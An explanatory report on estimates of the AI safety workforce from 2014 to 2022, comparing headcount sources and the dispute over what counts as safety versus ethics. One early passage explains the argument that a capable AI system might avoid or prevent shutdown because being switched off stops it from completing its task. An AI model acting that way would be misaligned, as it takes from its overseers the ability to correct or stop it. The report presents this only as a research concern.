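# How many people work on AI safety, and how they divide between catastrophic risk, algorithmic bias and job losses

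## Who counts as an AI safety researcher?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Many people in the field come from machine learning, others from law, economics, philosophy and computer security, and they work at AI companies, universities, charities and government institutes. No organization licenses or registers them, so any estimate of their number depends on who is included. The hardest part is deciding how to count people who work on three concerns: that very capable AI could cause a catastrophe, that systems already in use treat some groups of people unfairly, and that machines will take over paid work.

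### Three worries about AI

Advanced-AI risk is the risk of large-scale or irreversible harm from highly capable AI systems. The extreme case is human extinction, and writers call the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster "existential risk". AI might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, or people might lose control of the AI itself. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) gave a simple version of the loss of control in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. A system that selects whatever actions best complete its task cannot complete it once someone has switched the system off, so avoiding shutdown helps with almost any task, even a harmless one. This tendency would be a nuisance in a weak system, but a very capable system might prevent its owners from shutting it down.

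Algorithmic bias occurs when an automated system systematically treats some groups of people worse than others. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites a health algorithm, already in use, that referred Black patients for care less often than it should have. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues documented the case in 2019. Bias is one of several present harms, meaning harms that existing AI systems already cause. Others include loss of privacy and decisions that nobody is accountable for.

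Technological unemployment is the loss of work because machines take over tasks people were paid to do. For example, an insurance company might buy software that prices policies as well as its actuaries do, and then dismiss most of the actuaries. The harm comes from the software working well, which is one reason job losses fit awkwardly into a field that mostly studies failures and misuse.

### Narrow safety, broad safety and "AI ethics"

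In the narrow sense, AI safety means only work to reduce risk from advanced AI. The paper *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls this the "Catastrophic Conception" and finds that it is as old as the phrase "AI safety". In the broad sense, which the paper calls the "Safety Conception", the field covers work to prevent harms of any size from the development and use of AI. A person who audits hiring software for discrimination is an AI safety worker only in the broad sense.

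Both senses are in current use, often in official documents. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) observes that influential reports often use "safety" to mean managing the full range of risks from advanced AI. It gives the example of the *International AI Safety Report*, which Silva and Oduro note sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. AI companies tend to use the narrower sense. Silva and Oduro find that the companies' published safety frameworks converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and loss of control. A civil servant and a company employee can therefore mean different groups of people by "the AI safety workforce".

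"AI ethics" is the usual name for the research community concerned mainly with present harms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, took its literature from two of its conferences, both running since 2018: the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted solely to AI safety, so for that literature they expanded an earlier collection with papers from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers. In the resulting 3,550 papers, ethics research dealt mostly with injustice and tangible harms, while safety research tried to anticipate risks from what AI systems might become able to do. The two literatures also shared many concerns, including transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, so the labels distinguish communities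 better than they distinguish topics.

### The shared list of 2015

A 2015 paper on AI research priorities covered both the long-term control of AI and its effects on employment. It was written by Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Dewey, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; and Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, a charity that supports research on the risks of technology. *AI Magazine* published it after a conference on the future of AI whose participants had contributed to the draft.

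Russell and colleagues began with the economy. They wanted forecasts of which jobs machines would take over and in what order, and of how the wages of less skilled, creative and information workers would change. They asked about disruption to markets such as finance and insurance. They wanted to know which policies, such as apprenticeships, changes to the minimum wage or a basic income, would help people without work, and whether gross domestic product would still measure welfare in a heavily automated economy. A second group of topics covered law and ethics: liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, and the professional duties of computer scientists.

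The rest of the short-term list was computer science under four headings. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification. Validity concerns whether a system that meets its specification could still behave badly. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible might dump its dirt and clean it up again. Security means protecting the system from manipulation by outsiders, and control means keeping people able to intervene once it is running. The long-term list repeated these headings for AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks. Validity there included the problem of giving a powerful system human values, and control included the problem of shutting it down. Under this plan, work on risks from advanced AI was an extension of ordinary engineering rather than a separate profession.

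The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* accompanied an open letter and reports that the letter received more than 8,000 signatures. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two leading machine-learning researchers; Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who writes on automation; and Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on existential risk from AI. A longer guide for grant applicants, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, covered employment in more detail. Its questions included how long displaced workers had historically taken to find new jobs, and whether anyone could foresee the automation of an industry 20 years, 10 years or only six months ahead. Later chapters dealt with how to confine a dangerous AI system.

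The 2015 priorities paper did not list algorithmic bias. It came closest in remarking that inequality from automation might fall unevenly by race, class and gender, which concerns who loses income, not how an algorithm treats people. The Partnership on AI, which researchers from Apple, Amazon, Google and DeepMind, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft set up in late 2016, did include bias. When the research institute Data & Society (2017) joined, it reproduced the Partnership's seven themes, which included "Safety-critical AI", "Fair, Transparent and Accountable AI" and "AI, Labor and the Economy". According to the Partnership's *About Us* page, the safety theme concerned fields such as health care and transport, where a faulty system could kill patients or passengers. Both the paper and the Partnership therefore covered job losses, but the paper left out bias, and the Partnership dealt with everyday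 engineering safety rather than the risk from advanced AI.

### What a headcount adds up

Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) is the most detailed early count of the field, and its vocabulary is common in later counts. McAleese used "researcher" for anyone working on AI safety, including engineers and analysts, and counted them in full-time equivalents (FTEs). Two people who each work 20 hours a week in the field make one FTE. This unit suits his aim of estimating how much research the field could do, but it gives a lower total than a headcount would.

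He also separated technical from non-technical work. Technical work is research on AI systems themselves, through either machine learning experiments or more conceptual study of how they could go wrong. Non-technical work covers policy, governance and "meta-level" work, which is about the field itself and includes his own attempt to count it. He thought his technical estimate was more accurate than his non-technical one, partly because technical research is more clearly defined.

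The distinction between direct and indirect work also matters in practice. Direct work deals with the problem itself, for example by testing a model or drafting a regulation. Indirect work helps other people do that, through grants, recruitment, training or office administration. People counting the field have not applied this distinction consistently. After criticism from readers, McAleese removed two organisations from his non-technical list because they seemed to employ no full-time researchers, yet he added five people at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. For AI Impacts, a small research group, he found two researchers and two support staff on its website and left his estimate at three.

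### Why people want the number

People want to know the size of the field largely because they are deciding where to put money or a career. When the charity adviser GiveWell reviewed the field in August 2015, one of its standard questions was who else was working on it. Its review, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, listed a few small institutes, two of which had budgets of about $1 million a year each, and a $10 million donation from Elon Musk to the Future of Life Institute. The question matters because, according to McAleese, the value of extra work in an area is proportional to how neglected the area is.

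The argument relies on diminishing returns. The first people to enter a field can take the most promising questions, leaving less promising ones for later arrivals. If every doubling of the workforce brings the same amount of progress, the value of one more person is inversely proportional to the number already there. A newcomer to a field of 100 people then contributes about ten times as much as a newcomer to an otherwise similar field of 1,000.

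It is less clear whether research works like that, and a model in McAleese's own post suggests otherwise. He fitted a formula known as Lotka's law to posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research. Under the formula, the number of authors with *X* posts is *C*/*X*ⁿ, where *C* is the number with exactly one post. With *C* at 80 and *n* at 2.3, about 16 authors have two posts and about six have three. Doubling *C* doubles the total number of posts, because *C* multiplies every term. If progress simply followed the number of posts, the thousandth researcher would contribute as much as the hundredth, and a career adviser would learn very little from the headcount. McAleese warned that more posts need not mean faster progress, which seems right. But the neglectedness argument then needs evidence about how quickly returns diminish, which a headcount cannot provide.

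Most people who count AI safety researchers prefer a narrow definition of safety because someone deciding whether to work on extinction risk wants to know how many others already do. A thousand new auditors of hiring software would not make that field more crowded. McAleese accordingly defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and excluded shorter-term problems such as AI bias and the safety of self-driving cars. His definition also excludes research on job losses. His total of about 400 people therefore cannot show how many researchers worked on bias or what share of the wider field they made up.

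### The dispute over the labels

Many writers divide the two communities by time, calling bias a "near-term" problem and loss of control a "long-term" one. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, object to both terms. They argue that "near-term" is wrong because discrimination and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, and that it can belittle people who work on these problems as short-sighted. "Long-term" is probably wrong too, they argue, because failures of control could do serious harm within a decade, if they have not already, and the term flatters those who use it by implying they are far-sighted. These objections are strong because they are mostly factual, and they show that the two kinds of harm cannot be separated by when they occur.

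Bristow and colleagues also object to reserving "safety" for extinction risk. Someone whom the police wrongly pick out because of a biased system has good reason to consider that a safety issue. "Ethics" is no better as a name for the other camp, since concern for people in the distant future is itself an ethical position. *What Is AI Safety?* similarly argues, on different grounds, that the best account of the field draws no sharp boundary between catastrophic and lesser harms.

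Silva and Oduro argue most forcefully that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. They point out that most company frameworks set no threshold at which racial disparities in a model's behaviour would oblige the company to act, and they name NVIDIA's and Cohere's as exceptions. People on the other side reply that this misjudges the stakes. According to Bristow and colleagues, they fear that working only on present harms would be like rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

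A narrow headcount, such as a count of people working on extinction risk, can still be useful as long as it is labelled as such. But if readers mistake it for the number of people protecting the public from AI, one side or the other could lose funding or political attention, since both are scarce.

### One researcher, three answers

Suppose a university researcher spends half her week testing whether language models treat speakers of African American English worse than other people. She spends the other half looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce material its developer trained it to refuse.

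A narrow headcount in FTEs could count her as 0.5, for the half of her work that is on jailbreaks, if the counter accepts that jailbreak research reduces existential risk. McAleese's later *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) includes jailbreaks in technical safety, but it adds up the staff of organisations that he identified as working on safety. He told a commenter that this would miss a researcher who divides her time between safety and other work, so she would probably count as zero. If she took the same two projects to an organisation on his list, she might well count as one.

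Silva and Oduro classify papers instead of people, and give each paper a single class based on its title and abstract. Her jailbreak paper would go under safety and her dialect paper under ethics. They put work on social bias in language models under ethics unless the paper treats it mainly as a safety problem of frontier models, for instance as part of red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults). If she put both sets of tests into one paper, they would classify it by its main focus, which could depend on how she worded the abstract.

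A headcount in the broad sense would include all of her working time, since she spends both halves of her week preventing harm from AI. But *AI Safety vs. AI Security* limits safety to settings without an attacker. A jailbreak is an attack, so under that definition her bias tests would seem to count as safety work and her jailbreaks as security work.

A hundred researchers like her, each publishing one safety paper and one ethics paper, could add no safety researchers to the 2025 method's count. They would add a hundred safety papers and a hundred ethics papers to the classification of papers, and a hundred people to the broad headcount.

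## Where do the headcounts come from?

People who estimate the size of the AI safety field rarely survey it themselves. They use staff pages, databases and publication lists that other people made for other purposes, and many of these list things other than people, such as jobs or organisations. A jobs database can contain several entries for one person, while a map of organisations has one entry for a company with thousands of employees and one for a blog with a single author.

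### How a count goes wrong

Suppose someone searches in English to find out how many people in South Korea work on risks from advanced AI. She finds a research institute with 12 people on its staff page and a university group with four, so she reports 16.

Two of the 12 people on the institute's page left last year. Three others work on different problems, two testing hiring software for bias and one studying job losses. Of the remaining seven, one also belongs to the university group, so she has counted him twice. Her 16 entries contain only 10 people who work on advanced-AI risk. She has also missed two engineers who study how to keep AI systems under human control but call their subject "robust control", and a team of five whose website is entirely in Korean. Adding these seven people brings the correct count to 17.

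Her total is only one too low because her errors mostly cancelled out. In *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* (2023), the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours said it hoped its own errors would cancel out too. That is a reasonable hope for a rough total, but errors that cancel out in the total can still distort the division between concerns. Her list shows 16 people working on advanced-AI risk and nobody on bias or jobs, although three of the people on it work on those problems.

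### AI Watch

Issa Rice began building *AI Watch*, a public database of people and organisations in AI safety, in October 2017. Each basic entry records one position, with the person's name, organisation, job title and, if available, start and end dates. According to the instructions in *AI Watch and Org Watch*, Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry for the project, contributors take these details from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.

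The front page, dated 16 June 2024, gives a total of 9,061 positions, but the number of people is much smaller. Rice also lists the people at each of 155 organisations, about 2,060 names in all. Of these people, 199 appear under two or more organisations, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano appears under ten. Counting each person once and adding 17 people with no organisation gives roughly 1,800 people.

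Part of the gap between 1,800 and 9,061 exists because a person who changes job title can have several positions at one organisation. The rest probably comes from jobs outside AI safety, since AI Watch shares its database with Org Watch, a sister site that covers such jobs. For example, the instructions for contributors mention a file of positions at 80,000 Hours, which is not among the 155 organisations on AI Watch. Quoting 9,061 as the number of jobs in AI safety would be a mistake.

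Even the 1,800 are not all safety researchers. Rice says on AI Watch's *About* page that there are "no firm criteria" for inclusion. A person can qualify through original public work on AI safety, which might be an academic paper or just a substantial comment on a blog post. Office managers at safety organisations also qualify, but funders do not. At companies that build advanced AI, Rice tries to add only the people who work on safety, but adds everyone if it is impossible to tell who works on safety. This probably explains why OpenAI has 363 names, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, which is more than any other organisation.

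The lists also mix past and present staff. Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, appears under both companies. Stephen Hawking, who died in 2018, appears under two organisations. About two-thirds of the positions have no end date, so readers cannot tell whether those people are still in the job or left without anyone recording it.

Some people appear under two names. The instructions include a check for people with the same surname at the same organisation, which should catch pairs such as "Saif Khan" and "Saif M. Khan". Both names are still on the list for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University. The check cannot catch someone who uses different names at different organisations. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah is listed as "Christopher Olah" at OpenAI and "Chris Olah" at Anthropic, so he counts as two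 people in the 1,800.

The database therefore includes too many people to be an accurate list of current safety researchers. It also includes too few recent arrivals. It contains 931 positions that began in 2021, 534 that began in 2023 and only 32 that began in 2024. This fall must be largely due to slower data entry. Interns are also often missing, since most organisations leave them off their staff pages.

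AI Watch has a column for the subject of each position, but it is blank for 8,928 of the 9,061 positions. Of the other 133, 49 are tagged "technical research", 45 "general" and 25 "background", with a few under software engineering, popularisation, policy and strategy. There is no tag for bias or employment, so even a complete column would show what kind of work people do, but not which harms they work on.

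80,000 Hours used AI Watch for one of the three calculations behind its estimate. For each organisation, the analyst looked at the number of staff in total, the number in 2022 and the number of researchers, then judged how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked directly on existential risk. The analyst warned that the result could be too low if organisations were missing, or too high if the database counted people twice or included people who had left. The whole estimate took about two days, and more work seemed unlikely to change the conclusion that the field was small. That is probably right, but errors that wouldn't change that conclusion could still make the data unreliable for estimating how people divide between catastrophic risk, algorithmic bias and job losses.

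### Spreadsheets of organisations

McAleese's counts come from a spreadsheet that lists each organisation with an estimate of its FTEs. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, he ranked his evidence, with staff pages first, then answers from people who worked at the organisation, then publications and forum posts, and finally LinkedIn's employee counts. When a reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* asked how he had combined such evidence in the newer spreadsheet, he called the final number for each organisation an "intuitive guess".

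The guesses can be quite inaccurate. One reader noticed that Apart Research, a non-profit research group, was listed twice in the 2025 spreadsheet, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese agreed to remove the duplicate. The difference between the two numbers is more worrying than the duplication, because either number could have passed unnoticed on its own. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while McAleese had estimated 30.

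McAleese's figures are probably too low overall. A reader pointed out that his 2025 estimates for past years were higher than his 2022 ones, as if he kept finding people he had missed, and suggested that he was still undercounting by 50 to 100%. That percentage is weakly supported, because McAleese had also changed how he calculated past years, and the new method gave higher numbers for the same organisations.

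A count based on a spreadsheet of safety organisations is likely to miss other people too. Many academics study AI safety in departments that do not use the term, and McAleese's readers told him that his technical list left out many Chinese groups, including some that do use it. He agreed that AI companies might also have many staff who work on safety only some of the time.

The 2025 spreadsheet sorts technical organisations into categories. The largest are interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally), the safety of language models, and a miscellaneous group. These categories are research methods and topics within safety, and they do not separate work on advanced-AI risk from work on bias.

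### Staff pages and LinkedIn

McAleese had good reason to prefer staff pages, which usually come from the organisation itself and have one entry per person. But organisations also list many people who are not full-time safety researchers. In 2022, the page of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, at Cambridge, listed many affiliates, advisers and co-founders but only about three research staff. At the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also in Cambridge, McAleese found 21 research fellows, many of whom also worked at other organisations. He first estimated that it had 10 safety researchers, then lowered his estimate to four.

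People argued longer about how many researchers to count at CSET. McAleese saw a core group of about five researchers and another 20 to 30 people, and found that only about half of CSET's publications that year concerned AI governance. He settled on 10. A reader who claimed to have good information said the number of safety-focused researchers was well under 10. They disagreed because the staff page, which they could all see, didn't show how people spent their time.

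LinkedIn has the same problem on a larger scale. Its employee figures include everyone at a company, even sales staff, and members write their own job titles. A "research scientist" could be someone who studies deception by AI models or someone who makes the models faster.

Job titles are sometimes more helpful. The Partnership on AI, whose founding themes covered safety, fairness and labour, lists a "Head of AI Safety", a "Head of Inclusive Research and Design" and a "Lead of AI, Labor and the Economy". Its staff page shows roughly how the organisation is divided between the three areas. But these titles identify who leads each programme, and most of the other staff work on policy, communications or administration for the whole organisation.

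### Google Scholar labels

Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, lets researchers label their profiles with their interests. McAleese counted about 45 profiles with the label "AI governance" in 2022. In 2025 he found more than 300, and took this as evidence that the field had grown.

The increase is probably real in part, but the count also rises when people already in the field add a label to their profiles. A law professor who has written about algorithms for 20 years, for example, can add "AI governance" in a minute. People also have little reason to remove a label when they move to another subject. In any one year, though, the count is more likely to be too low than too high, because it misses everyone who has no profile, prefers a different label or writes it in another language.

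Adding the labels to an organisational count can also count some people twice. McAleese avoided this in 2022 by checking where the 45 people worked, and found only about eight who were not already at an organisation on his list.

The label "AI governance" is a poor guide to which problem someone works on, because it fits both a lawyer who works on discriminatory credit scoring and one who works on treaties about superhuman AI. McAleese reported figures for only one label, but someone could compare several, such as "AI safety", "algorithmic fairness" and "future of work", and check how many people use more than one.

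### Authors of posts and papers

To find researchers who did not belong to any organisation, McAleese collected posts from the Alignment Forum and counted the distinct authors. A reader objected that this counted many people twice. Several of the most prominent authors that year worked at organisations already in the spreadsheet, including Christiano at the Alignment Research Center, Eliezer Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Victoria Krakovna at DeepMind. McAleese then looked up every author from about the previous six months and found about 80 who were not at any of the listed organisations. They included independent researchers, students and participants in training programmes.

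The hand check fixed the double counting, but the count still depended on who posts on the forum, an English-language website for a particular community. It would miss a researcher who publishes only at conferences, or only in Chinese, and would include a student who wrote one post and then took a job in banking.

Counting authors also works for companies. McAleese counted the authors named on papers that DeepMind had tagged as safety research, and sorted OpenAI's publications, which had no such tags, by hand. This method includes people whom a staff page would not identify as safety researchers. It can also overcount, since a chemist who contributes to a single paper on dangerous chemical knowledge is added to the total.

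Collections of safety papers don't give a headcount directly, because a team of 10 might write one paper in a year while one person writes five, and a policy adviser might write none. Some collections are reading lists, such as the annotated bibliography that the Center for Human-Compatible AI, at Berkeley, started in December 2016, which includes textbooks, videos and course materials. Others aim to cover a literature, like the collection of safety and ethics papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assembled. Readers can use titles and abstracts to sort papers by subject, so papers are more useful than staff lists for studying how the field divides, as long as nobody treats a share of papers as a share of people. Conference papers offer a larger sample of the same kind.

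### The 80,000 Hours census

80,000 Hours has collected information directly from people who want to work in the field. It began with a census of people interested in "longtermist" work (work to improve the long-term future). Respondents could complete the form with just a name, an email address and a LinkedIn profile. About two years later, 80,000 Hours ran a similar survey for people interested in reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and in 2026 it moved the questions to user accounts on its website.

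Each entry in the census is one respondent, which avoids some of the problems with counting positions and organisations. But 80,000 Hours designed the census for recruitment, and shares the answers with employers and people looking for co-founders. It is as much for students who hope to work on AI safety as for people with ten years' experience, and a senior researcher who is happy in her job has little reason to fill it in. The number of entries could therefore be above or below the number of people in the field, and there is no good way to tell which without knowing how many respondents already work in it.

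The census is also aimed at people interested in catastrophic risk. An expert on hiring discrimination might never see it or might decide it was not for her, so the census cannot show how many people work on bias.

### Maps and directories

AISafety.com is a volunteer-run website whose lists are about preventing human extinction from AI. *Map of AI Safety v2* introduced its map of the field, which replaced one from 2023. Users can suggest corrections, and the map has a "graveyard" for discontinued projects. It is therefore much more current than AI Watch. A copy from March 2026 includes several recently founded groups.

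The map has 16 categories, including advocacy, governance, funding, blogs, podcasts and three kinds of research. An entry can be an organisation, a training course or one person's newsletter, so the number of entries is a poor guide to the number of people. For a headcount, the map is mainly useful as a checklist of organisations to look up. Its makers chose the entries for their connection to extinction risk, so groups that work only on bias or employment are mostly absent, and no category would separate them if they were included.

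*AI Civil Society Database*, a Stanford project by Bernholz and Blake, has a wider scope. It lists organisations concerned with "trustworthy" or "safe" AI, and people who work on fairness often use the word "trustworthy". The database could therefore help to show how organisations divide, though not how many people each one employs. Bernholz and Blake also wanted to test a suspicion that a small group of closely connected people was behind hundreds of new organisations. If that is right, counting organisations would greatly exaggerate the field's growth, since one founder with three charities would be counted as three new entrants.

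### A question nobody seems to ask

None of these sources includes people's own accounts of how they divide their time between advanced-AI risk, algorithmic bias and job losses, and no other survey that does has turned up. A researcher who spends half her week on biased language models and half on jailbreaks could easily report that split, but anyone using the existing records has to guess it from her employer, job title or latest paper.

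Surveys of the safety community are only a partial substitute. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, ran one survey of alignment researchers and another of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. It released the anonymised answers, according to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. Answers from these two groups alone would not show how the wider field divides, even with a perfect question about working time. A useful survey would also have to reach fairness researchers and labour economists, many of whom would not describe themselves as working on AI safety.

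It is also hard to find separate headcounts for each type of risk, such as misuse of AI or misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend). A reader asked Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, whether anyone had made such counts. He replied that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates, but they were still unpublished.

In the table, the direction of error refers to the number of people currently working on advanced-AI risk.

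| Source | Unit counted | Last update | Likely direction of error | Shows the division? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | Position | June 2024 | Too high for past and non-safety staff; too low for newcomers | No |
| McAleese's spreadsheet | FTEs at each organisation | 2025 | Probably too low | No |
| Staff pages | Person | Varies | Often too high for listed organisations | Sometimes, through job titles |
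| LinkedIn | Employee | Varies | Too high without checking jobs | Sometimes, through job titles |
| Google Scholar "AI governance" label | Profile | 2025 count | Probably too low, but may exaggerate growth | No |
| Alignment Forum | Author | 2022 count | Too low for the whole field | No |
| 80,000 Hours census | Respondent | 2026 | Could be either | No |
| AISafety.com map | Organisation or project | March 2026 copy | Cannot give a headcount alone | No |
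| Bernholz and Blake | Organisation | About 2024 | Too high if the same people run several | Possibly, by organisation |
| Collections of papers | Paper | Varies | Misses people who do not publish | Yes, for papers but not people |

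## How many people worked on AI safety between 2014 and 2022?

In 2015 probably no more than about 30 people did research on existential risk from AI. By the end of 2022 the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers were trying to reduce it, though the true number could easily have been half or double that. Both figures use the narrow sense of AI safety. Detailed counts began only in 2022, so the evidence for the early years is mostly budgets and memories.

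### What the money paid for, 2014–2017

The fullest record of the early field is Seb Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). He added up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and he forecast $10.5 million for 2017.

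Two institutes did almost all the work on AI safety in 2014. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), at Oxford, studied broad questions about humanity's long-term prospects and did a little technical research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, did technical research with little focus on deep learning, the method behind most of today's advanced AI. MIRI accounted for much of the field's growth in 2015, when a few industry researchers also began working on AI safety.

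By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme, but most were tiny. Many were university projects with grants from the Future of Life Institute. MIRI still had the largest research group, with seven research fellows at the end of the year. Google DeepMind probably came second, with three or four FTEs, most of them recent arrivals. Farquhar put OpenAI and Google Brain, another Google research group, at 0.5 to 1.5 FTEs. A group at Yale that studied the global politics of AI paid its members little or nothing. Others had started doing outreach, ethics research and "rationality training", which teaches people to reason better.

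These budgets give a rough idea of how many people worked in the field. MIRI spent about $1.75 million in 2016, or $250,000 for each research fellow. If every organisation had spent that much per researcher, the field's money would have paid for seven researchers in 2014, 13 in 2015 and 26 in 2016. The real numbers were probably somewhat higher, because many academics and charity workers cost much less.

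Spending also grew faster than the number of people. It doubled between 2015 and 2016, but the number of researchers may not have. Farquhar assumed that a company spent $300,000 a year on each researcher, including overheads and computing. He noted that someone who left a poorly funded charity for OpenAI could cost about ten times as much as before, and several important researchers had moved from MIRI and FHI to DeepMind and OpenAI.

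Someone who was around in 2015 later recalled at most 30 people doing what he would have called research on existential risk from AI. McAleese had estimated about 50 FTEs for that year but accepted that this was too high. FHI had 16 staff by 2015, including administrators. With MIRI's handful of researchers and a few people elsewhere, 30 seems about right as an upper limit.

Farquhar left out people who worked on verification, auditing or transparency "for other reasons", such as an engineer who checks the software in a medical device. He also left out near-term AI policy, although he noticed many people from outside the safety community moving into it. His totals would therefore exclude a lawyer who studied biased sentencing software and most economists who studied automation.

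### Where "fewer than 100" came from

80,000 Hours published several of the figures that people later repeated. Its *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) put total funding at "well under $10 million a year". In a longer profile for the charity the following year, Robert Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working directly on the problem.

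Wiblin gave the same footnote for this headcount as for his estimate that the field would spend $9 million in 2017. That sum closely matches the $9.09 million total that another writer later attributed to Farquhar. The headcount therefore probably came from spending data, and nobody may have counted individual people. It was safe enough as an upper limit, but readers who took it to mean "nearly 100" would have overestimated the field's size in 2017.

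Wiblin included research on strategy and policy, and the first question he listed for those researchers was how to respond to technological unemployment. But he treated think tanks that mainly studied employment, driverless cars or autonomous weapons as a separate group working on "short-term issues". His 100 might have included an FHI researcher who studied mass unemployment, but probably not an economist at the Brookings Institution who studied the same thing.

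Todd, also of 80,000 Hours, gave a much lower number for the same year. In a 2022 Twitter thread, he wrote that the field had about ten groups with about ten researchers each, or 100 people, up from about 30 in 2017. McAleese quoted the thread, and Todd replied that he had written it off the top of his head and had missed the last year of growth. By then he had settled on 300 technical researchers, which he thought was more likely to be too high than too low.

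McAleese found several other figures for technical researchers. A Vox article gave about 50 for 2020, and a presentation gave fewer than 100 for 2021. Two forum posts from 2022 gave 100 to 200 and about 150. He did not explain how any of these writers reached their numbers, so the figures are mainly evidence of what informed people believed at the time.

By his figures, about 2,000 people were "highly engaged" in effective altruism in 2021, and 450 of them were working on AI safety. The 450 is several times the number of technical researchers in the presentation from the same year. Both counts can be right if many of the 450 worked on policy, worked part-time, or had support jobs.

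### Leech and the hidden academics

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (Leech 2020) argued that figures like "fewer than 100" missed much relevant work in universities. Leech first looked at people the safety community already knew about. Since late 2018, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, and he knew of 37 who worked on safety full-time. An annual review of safety research covered about 110 researchers who had published in 2019. Many people were on both lists, so he could not add them together, but these figures make Vox's 50 for 2020 look plausible as a count of full-time researchers.

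Leech then estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. Most of their work had nothing to do with controlling very advanced systems, but he thought some of it would help in two ways. Work that makes AI more capable sometimes also makes current systems safer, and some of the methods may carry over to more advanced AI. Other academics study the safety of current systems directly, and some of their methods may carry over too. He wrote the relevant share of academic AI research as:

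SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that aims to increase capabilities, and CS is the share of that research that overlaps with short-term safety. S is the share of AI research that is on short-term safety itself, and SL is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety.

If there are 90,000 academics and, using invented percentages, C is 90%, CS is 5%, S is 2% and SL is 10%, the relevant share is 0.45% plus 0.2%, or 0.65%, which is equivalent to 585 researchers. If SL is 20%, the answer doubles to 1,170, because both terms are multiplied by SL. Nobody has a good way to measure SL, and Leech admitted that none of the values was obvious.

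He also assumed that academic work in related areas was 80% less effective than work aimed directly at advanced AI, so the 585 researchers in the example would contribute as much as 117 dedicated ones. He left FHI and other university groups in the safety community out of the academic total to avoid counting anyone twice.

His list of relevant fields included parts of algorithmic fairness, along with subjects such as transparency. His is the only estimate from this period that clearly gives research on bias any weight. But he included it only because it might help people control advanced AI, so his model can't be used to estimate how many people worked on bias.

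Readers disagreed about how much academic work should count. One thought the main problems needed focused attention and guessed that the safety community did about 70% of the work, weighted by value, which would require a discount much larger than 80%. Another pointed out that nobody says animal welfare gets plenty of attention just because thousands of academics study animals. This seems a good reason not to add Leech's academics to a count of people trying to prevent a catastrophe.

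A reader who helped hospitals adopt AI for radiology thought Leech had missed people in industry. His own team was building extra models to detect unusual scans, because medical AI can fail on images unlike its training data, and he thought every major company using machine learning had similar problems. Leech later wrote of his post that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". That is probably fair, which would make the post unreliable as a headcount.

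### McAleese's tables

McAleese's count of September 2022 was much more concrete, giving a guess for each organisation with a lower and an upper bound. The 22 rows of his technical table add up to 277 FTEs (range 99 to 558), and the 13 rows of his non-technical table add up to 86 (range 41 to 203).

The largest row in the technical table is "Other", with the 80 people McAleese had found through the Alignment Forum. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is next with 25, followed by DeepMind and OpenAI with 20 each. He gave Anthropic 15 but had little confidence in the number. By these estimates, the three companies employed about a fifth of the technical researchers.

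He got the ends of each range by adding up the lower and upper bounds for every group. The total could be as low as 99 only if he had overestimated nearly every group by as much as he thought possible. If his errors were independent, many would cancel out, and the technical range would be roughly 200 to 375. But some errors probably affected many groups at once. For example, he may have been too generous about who counted as a safety researcher. He also warned that he had probably missed some groups, which the ranges don't account for.

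The two tables total 363 FTEs. McAleese rounded the technical figure up to 300 and the non-technical figure up to 100, giving the commonly quoted total of 400, about a tenth of which is rounding. He also suggested, "to be conservative", that the right order of magnitude was about 100.

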